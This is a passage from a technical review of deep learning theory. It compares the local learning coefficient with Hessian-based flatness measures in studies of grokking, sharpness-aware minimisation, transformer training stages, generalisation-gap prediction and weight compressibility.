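λ is defined for the population loss, but a memorising solution minimises only the training loss. Cullen and colleagues' proof for the memorising case averages the loss over the full table, yet treats the fitted weights as a minimum of that average.

If we use the training loss throughout, the earlier argument that typical interpolating solutions have the same λ applies again. With 40% of the table used for training, λ would be about 29,800 for both memorising and generalising solutions. But the argument assumes typical labels, and labels that follow a rule can be an exception.

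In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) constructs a memorising network and a generalising network for the same task. The inputs are lists of d values, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The memorising ReLU network uses one hidden unit per training example. The generalising network can use just four units, one for each combination of the first two values. Every training example activates exactly one unit in either network, and Harwani proves that the two Hessians have the same trace.

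One can also calculate the other quantities. The table assumes 20 inputs, 1,000 evenly spread training examples, and outgoing weights of 1 or −1. Both networks have 1,000 hidden units, but a small negative bias switches off 996 of them in the generalising network.

| Quantity | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm | 382,000 | about 16 |
| Hessian trace | 22 | 22 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.022 | about 1 |
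| Hessian rank | 1,000 | 76 |
| λ of the training loss | 500 | 38 |

The trace favours neither network, the largest eigenvalue favours the memorising one, and λ strongly favours the generalising one. The λ of the training loss can therefore differ greatly between memorising and generalising solutions, even though both fit every training example.

But λ is exactly half the Hessian rank in both networks, so counting flat directions gives the same ranking. Every formula that Cullen and colleagues apply to modular addition is also half the rank of a matrix of first or second derivatives. Their theory therefore compares numbers of curved directions and does not test the higher-order degeneracy that can make λ differ from half the rank.

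### λ and curvature across the transition

Only Cullen and colleagues appear to have tracked both λ and curvature through grokking. They averaged results over 100 training runs and estimated λ and the Hessian trace from the training data alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ and the trace both rose to a peak before the network generalised, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose.

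Neither quantity clearly moved first. The two curves are closely aligned until the end of the transition, and averaging over 100 runs could hide a small difference in timing. After accuracy levelled off, λ kept falling until it reached a plateau, but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was simplifying the network while the remaining active directions became steeper.

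The sampler's settings may explain part of the agreement. The estimate is roughly proportional to the trace when most curvatures are well below the threshold c or when the sampling run is very short. Here nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so c is about 0.17, and a flat direction reaches only about 30% of its final variance after 700 steps of size 10⁻⁴.

The later divergence can occur without higher-order degeneracy. Suppose a quadratic basin has 100 eigenvalues of 0.1, and training replaces them with ten eigenvalues of 2. The trace doubles from 10 to 20, while the estimate from a full-length sampling run would drop from 18.8 to 4.6.

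The rise and fall of λ also appeared with other primes, network widths, weight decays and learning rates. Cullen and colleagues held the sampler's settings fixed, so the runs are comparable. Higher learning rates lowered the peak in λ and reduced the average gap between training and validation accuracy. The researchers see this as consistent with a preference for low λ, but say they have not derived SGD's behaviour from the theory.

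A network that is still moving between solutions may not be at a minimum, which makes λ hard to interpret. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that the lowest Hessian eigenvalue in networks that learned several tasks at once reached about −63 with a weight decay of 1 and −17 with a weight decay of 0.1. Networks without weight decay also had negative eigenvalues but did not grok.

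Other curvature measures change before generalisation, though without a matching estimate of λ. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) cites earlier results on modular arithmetic in which curvature at right angles to the training path rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Artificially increasing this curvature did not speed up grokking. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that a measure based on the whole Hessian spectrum best captures the suddenness of grokking. That result is consistent with either account, since the whole spectrum contains both the size of the curvatures and the number of flat directions.

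### Experiments that change flatness

Power and colleagues had already linked generalisation to flatness. They trained several networks to compose permutations of five objects until about half had generalised. The flatter networks tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness and validation accuracy.

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tracked relative flatness in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. This measure combines the curvature in one layer with the size of that layer's weights, and is low for flat solutions. It stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply around the start of generalisation. Neural collapse, in which the network's internal representations of examples from the same class draw together, began earlier, while the network was still memorising.

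Han and colleagues then prevented neural collapse while training an image classifier, which did not reduce its accuracy. Rewarding sharp solutions did reduce accuracy, which rose on new images only after they removed the reward. When they kept the reward throughout training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was around 60%, compared with about 78% without it. They conclude that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

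But relative flatness also depends on the network's confidence. If a two-class classifier is 99% sure of its answers, doubling its last layer's weights makes it 99.99% sure and cuts relative flatness by a factor of about 24, without changing any classification. Rewarding sharpness also works against the ordinary loss, because the reward is effective only while the network's predictions are uncertain. Accuracy may therefore have dropped partly because the reward interfered with fitting the data.

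Harwani used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to test whether flatness is enough to cause grokking. At each step, SAM updates the weights using the gradient from a point a short distance uphill, which steers training towards flatter regions. None of the 180 transformers trained on modular addition with SAM alone grokked, but 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did, some of which also used SAM.

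For one-layer transformers and p = 97, the largest Hessian eigenvalue averaged less than 0.002 with SAM alone at every strength tested, and 0.16 with weight decay alone. By this measure, the SAM-only networks, which memorised, were much flatter. This is strong evidence that low curvature alone does not produce generalisation, but weaker evidence against a preference for flatness at equal loss. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing and push both the cross-entropy loss and its curvature towards zero, so the memorising networks may have been flatter simply because they were more confident.

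Adding SAM to weight decay made these transformers grok up to four times sooner. But in the fastest setting, the largest eigenvalue at the end of training was 0.73, higher than with weight decay alone, so flatter final solutions cannot explain the speed-up.

Harwani suggests that SAM makes memorising solutions unstable earlier than ordinary gradient descent does. In a direction with curvature h, SAM behaves approximately as if the curvature were h(1 + ah) for some positive constant a, so it becomes unstable at a lower curvature. But in the example with 1,000 units, the generalising network has the larger top eigenvalue, so it would become unstable before the memorising one.

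### Weight decay without flatness or λ

Weight decay can produce delayed generalisation even when neither curvature nor λ distinguishes the solutions. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses gradient descent with very small steps and weak weight decay. Training first reaches a set of solutions almost as it would without weight decay. It then moves slowly along that set towards smaller weights, over a time inversely proportional to the weight decay strength.

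*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a linear model with three weights that learns to add three numbers from one example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, but only (1, 1, 1) gives the correct sum for all inputs. Training quickly reaches the plane of weights that sum to 3, then moves straight to (1, 1, 1), the point on the plane with the smallest norm. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0 and λ is 1/2 everywhere on the plane. Only the prior distinguishes these solutions in the free energy.

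In larger networks, the evidence for a weight-norm explanation is mixed. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that grokked without weight decay while its norm increased. The paper attributes grokking to a delayed change in the network's internal features. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking with a rising norm. A smaller norm is therefore not necessary for generalisation, even if weight decay often causes it.

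A smaller norm also makes each update larger relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that this relative step size matters more than the norm, and triggers grokking at chosen times by raising the learning rate. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) holds the norm at different fixed levels and the learning rate constant to separate the two effects. Tracking λ and the Hessian spectrum in such runs would show whether they still change when a network groks at a fixed weight norm.

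## Where measured degeneracy and measured curvature disagree in trained networks

Near the end of Cullen and colleagues' grokking runs, the estimated λ kept falling while the Hessian trace began to rise. Other researchers have measured both λ and curvature in image classifiers and transformers, and the two often agree. Where they disagree, the cause is hard to identify because most of these studies measure curvature by the trace or the largest eigenvalue, and neither measures how many directions are curved.

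### Training settings and optimisers that change both

In Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, although most runs reached a training loss of zero. These changes also tend to lower curvature. A stronger penalty on large weights also came with a lower λ. Lau and colleagues did not plot curvature for these networks, so either degeneracy or curvature can explain the results.

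A useful test on ResNet18 would measure both λ and curvature and compare them between runs that share the same settings, because a setting that differs between runs can affect both and make them correlate. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) gives an example from a sweep over learning rates and network sizes. A proxy measure and the largest Hessian eigenvalue seemed to have a strong negative correlation, but most of it came from the learning rate, which raised the proxy and lowered the eigenvalue. The correlation largely disappeared among networks with similar learning rates.

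*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent, which takes shorter steps in steep directions and longer ones in flat directions. Saghir and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Networks trained with natural gradient descent had a higher estimated λ across a range of sizes, and a higher Hessian trace. The optimisers therefore ranked in the same order on both measures. However, the networks were not matched by loss, which matters because λ often rises as the loss falls.

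In another experiment, the estimated λ often rose when training switched from SGD to natural gradient descent after λ had stabilised. It did not rise when SGD continued at a learning rate 100 times higher, so larger steps alone do not explain the increase. The experiment did not track the trace.

The measures did differ during training. With both optimisers, λ levelled off while the trace kept falling. A network drifting along a valley of constant λ would show this pattern, but so would any quadratic basin whose steepest directions became less steep but stayed well above the estimator's threshold.

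### A regression transformer in which the curves part

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a clearer disagreement. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, where each sequence has a new random rule. Carroll and colleagues later used the same task. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off. The transformer first learned to predict as well as possible without using the earlier pairs in a sequence, then learned to use those pairs, and later specialised to the kind of data it was trained on. Five runs with different random seeds went through very similar stages.

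Hoogland and colleagues also measured the Hessian trace and largest eigenvalue, using 1,024 samples.

| Period | Estimated λ | Trace and largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage, up to about step 20,000 | Rises | Rise |
| Rest of the second stage | Rises | Fall |
| Third stage, up to about step 120,000 | Falls | Fall |
| Rest of the third stage | Falls | Rise |

The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. This comparison is partly circular because λ was used to define the boundaries. However, two of the boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss, so the Hessian measures missed at least one change that can be identified without λ.

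Hoogland and colleagues explain that the largest eigenvalues dominate these measures and hide changes in the other directions. If so, the missing information may still be in the Hessian. The next table shows three hypothetical quadratic basins, each with 110 curved directions, using a threshold of c = 1, which is about what Hoogland and colleagues' sampler settings imply. The repaired log determinant is ½·Σ log(1 + h/c), the same form as Smith and Le's correction.

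| Hessian eigenvalues | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Repaired log determinant | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 100, a hundred of 0.1 | 1,010 | 100 | 27.8 | 9.5 |
| Ten of 50, a hundred of 1 | 600 | 50 | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| Ten of 80, a hundred of 0.1 | 810 | 80 | 26.7 | 9.5 |

From the first basin to the second, the estimated λ triples while the trace and largest eigenvalue fall. From the second to the third, the estimated λ falls while the other two rise. Hoogland and colleagues observed these same two kinds of disagreement, yet here the true λ is 55 in every basin and there are no higher-order terms. The repaired log determinant rises and falls with the estimated λ at both steps. Measuring this determinant in the transformer would show whether the disagreement is between degeneracy and curvature or only between two summaries of the same eigenvalues.

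The transformer was also not at a minimum for most of training. Cullen and colleagues warn that the trace is then only a signed average, because negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones. The trace might fall because the steep directions became flatter, or because more directions began to curve downwards. Hoogland and colleagues have no theory of what the λ estimate means away from a minimum, although their estimates were stable when the sampler stayed close to the starting point.

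### Attention heads in a small language model

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, made a similar comparison in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Hoogland and colleagues had already used λ to divide the model's training into five stages. The model learned common pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) in the first stage and longer phrases in the second. In the third and fourth, it developed heads that work together to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The fifth stage covers the rest of training.

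The Hessian trace of the whole model showed the first and third stage boundaries but not the second. After the fourth stage, λ mostly stopped rising, but the trace kept increasing.

Wang and colleagues also estimated λ for individual heads by varying only one head's weights. Heads that do similar things, such as attending to the previous token or memorising phrases, had similar λ curves. The trace, restricted to one head in the same way, separated some kinds of heads in the first layer. In the second layer, however, one of the two heads that continue repeated phrases had a trace curve much like those of the heads that memorise phrases. The trace curves were also noisier, which made it hard to tell real peaks from measurement error.

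At the end of training, ranking the heads by the trace or by λ gave a similar order, so the two measures differ mainly in how they describe the heads' development. Wang and colleagues take the partial agreement as support for the λ estimates, because the trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the λ estimate uses gradients at many nearby points.

Wang and colleagues also tried the Hessian rank, which is a fairer comparison because it counts curved directions instead of adding up their curvature. They estimated it by counting the eigenvalues above a threshold, set either at 500 throughout training or at 7% of the largest eigenvalue, which reached about 5,000. Neither version showed the stages clearly. They call the results inconclusive because the spectrum had no obvious gap at which to set the threshold.

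The sampler's settings suggest a better threshold of about 6.7, which is the λ estimate's own threshold at nβ = 30 and γ = 200. A direction with a curvature of 100 therefore adds 0.47 to the estimated λ but nothing to a rank that counts only eigenvalues above 500. Because the two measurements covered very different parts of the spectrum, the failure of this rank estimate is only weak evidence that Hessian rank cannot match λ. No study appears to have compared estimated λ with a log determinant or an effective parameter count at the same threshold in a trained network.

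### What differences in timing can show

Measurements over time describe a single run, but the two accounts concern which solutions learning favours at comparable loss. If the loss is falling, a rise in λ or curvature may simply accompany the better fit. The rising trace in the last stage of the language model, for example, does not show that training favours sharp solutions. Similarly, a λ curve with clearer turning points does not show that λ causes the changes the curve reveals.

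Periods of nearly constant loss are more informative. If λ falls while the trace rises during such a period, training is moving as the degeneracy account predicts and against a preference for a small trace. This happened in Cullen and colleagues' networks after they had generalised, and in the regression transformer late in its third stage. Wang and colleagues interpret a falling λ at constant loss as a network discarding unnecessary information.

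Even so, this pattern counts only against the trace version of the curvature account. In the table of imaginary basins, moving from the second basin to the third lowers the estimated λ and raises the trace, but halves the repaired log determinant. If the posterior is Gaussian, it therefore gives the third basin more probability than the second at equal loss, as the Bayesian version predicts.

A stronger test would be to train many networks with identical settings and compare them at the same loss. If some solutions had a lower λ and others a lower log determinant, their relative frequency would show which quantity training favours. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

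### Predicting performance on new data

The generalisation gap is a network's loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. No study appears to have compared how well estimated λ and sharpness predict this gap in the same networks. The closest is *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025), which compared several curvature measures, including one closely related to the λ estimate.

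They call this measure the soft rank. It is the effective parameter count with the threshold c set to the weight decay coefficient, so in a quadratic basin it is twice the λ estimated at that threshold.

The measure comes from a classical formula. As the number of examples n grows, the expected gap multiplied by n approaches the trace of C·(H + cI)⁻¹ for small c, where C is the covariance of the gradients and I is the identity matrix. Shoham and colleagues show that C equals H if the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and if its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. The formula then reduces to the soft rank.

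For networks that are not calibrated, the soft rank is multiplied by the ratio of the squared error to the network's own uncertainty. The soft rank can be estimated from the training data, but this ratio cannot be estimated reliably that way, because an overfitted network makes almost no errors on that data.

Shoham and colleagues tested the measures on three small architectures, trained on 5,000 to 20,000 images from three datasets. They varied the weight decay, batch size and learning rate, and approximated the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each measure and the gap. The last column converts this into the share of network pairs that the measure puts in the right order, assuming no ties.

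| Measure | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Repaired log determinant | 0.82 | 91% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

This is good evidence that the number of curved directions predicts the gap much better than their total steepness does. λ could therefore easily outperform the trace without capturing anything beyond the Hessian. In these networks, accounting for higher-order degeneracy could improve on the soft rank only by correcting the remaining 8% of pairs.

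The soft rank and the repaired log determinant include the weight decay coefficient, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue do not. Weight decay also affects the gap, so part of the first two measures' advantage may come from this extra information. Comparing networks with the same weight decay would show how much. The predictions became less accurate as overfitting increased, especially those from the soft rank.

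Dinh and colleagues object that rescaling the weights can make a good network arbitrarily sharp. The soft rank partly avoids this objection because, as c approaches zero, it approaches the Hessian rank, which rescaling does not change. With weight decay, rescaled copies of a network also have different penalties, so they are not equivalent during training.

Other recent work also finds the usual curvature measures inadequate. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) argues that the trace and the largest eigenvalue each reflect only part of the spectrum, and that how unevenly the eigenvalues are spread matters more for generalisation. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, the trace correlates at about −0.52 with the generalisation gap, so networks with more curvature tended to have smaller gaps.

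### Predicting how far a network can be compressed

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested λ against a different outcome, compressibility. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to values on an evenly spaced grid. For each model they found the critical grid size, the smallest number of grid intervals that keeps the rise in loss within 0.5. A network that tolerates a coarser grid is more compressible.

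Their theory connects this to the volume law. If a grid cell can be no larger than the region of good parameters, whose volume is V(ε), each parameter needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits, where d is the number of parameters. Networks with a higher λ should therefore need a finer grid.

The estimated λ and the critical grid size rose together during training, and linear fits over selected ranges of checkpoints had R² of 0.98 or more. Results were similar for other loss tolerances. When Urdshals and colleagues instead compressed the weight matrices by lowering their rank, networks with a higher λ usually tolerated less compression, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model.

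These fits are weaker evidence than they appear. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the critical grid size follows a similar curve when plotted against the training step, because λ rises steadily during training in most of the models. Any other quantity that rose steadily might fit as well, and they did not include a Hessian measure for comparison.

The formula also does not explain the size of the effect. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds. In the model with 14 million parameters, raising λ by 100 should increase the critical grid size by about 0.0005%, far too little to detect. Urdshals and colleagues recognise that estimates this low are unrealistic and compare them only within a single model.

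Curvature should also matter at this tolerance. The derivation leaves out the constant in the volume law, which contains the Hessian determinant. At ε = 0.5, the λ term contributes λ/d bits per parameter. In a quadratic basin, quadrupling every nonzero Hessian eigenvalue adds another 2λ/d bits per parameter without changing λ.

Rounding to a grid with spacing Δ produces errors with variance of about Δ²/12, so when the errors are small, the loss rises by about Δ²·tr H/24. The critical grid size should then grow in proportion to the range of the weights times the square root of the trace. The λ estimates may also partly reflect the trace, as they do when most curvatures are well below the threshold of 10 used here.

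Urdshals and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles a curvature comparison, in which they added Gaussian noise to the weights and found the noise level at which the loss rose by 0.5. For small noise of equal strength in every weight, the rise depends on the trace of the Hessian. This noise level had no simple relationship with λ during training, which they think is probably due to changes in the size of the weights. When they made the noise proportional to each weight, networks with a higher λ mostly tolerated less of it.

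*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses a similar adjustment, measuring sharpness relative to parameter size to reduce the effect of rescaling. The noise experiments suggest that some disagreements between λ and curvature in language models may come from the scale of the weights. A direct test would be to measure the adjusted trace alongside λ and use both to predict the critical grid size.
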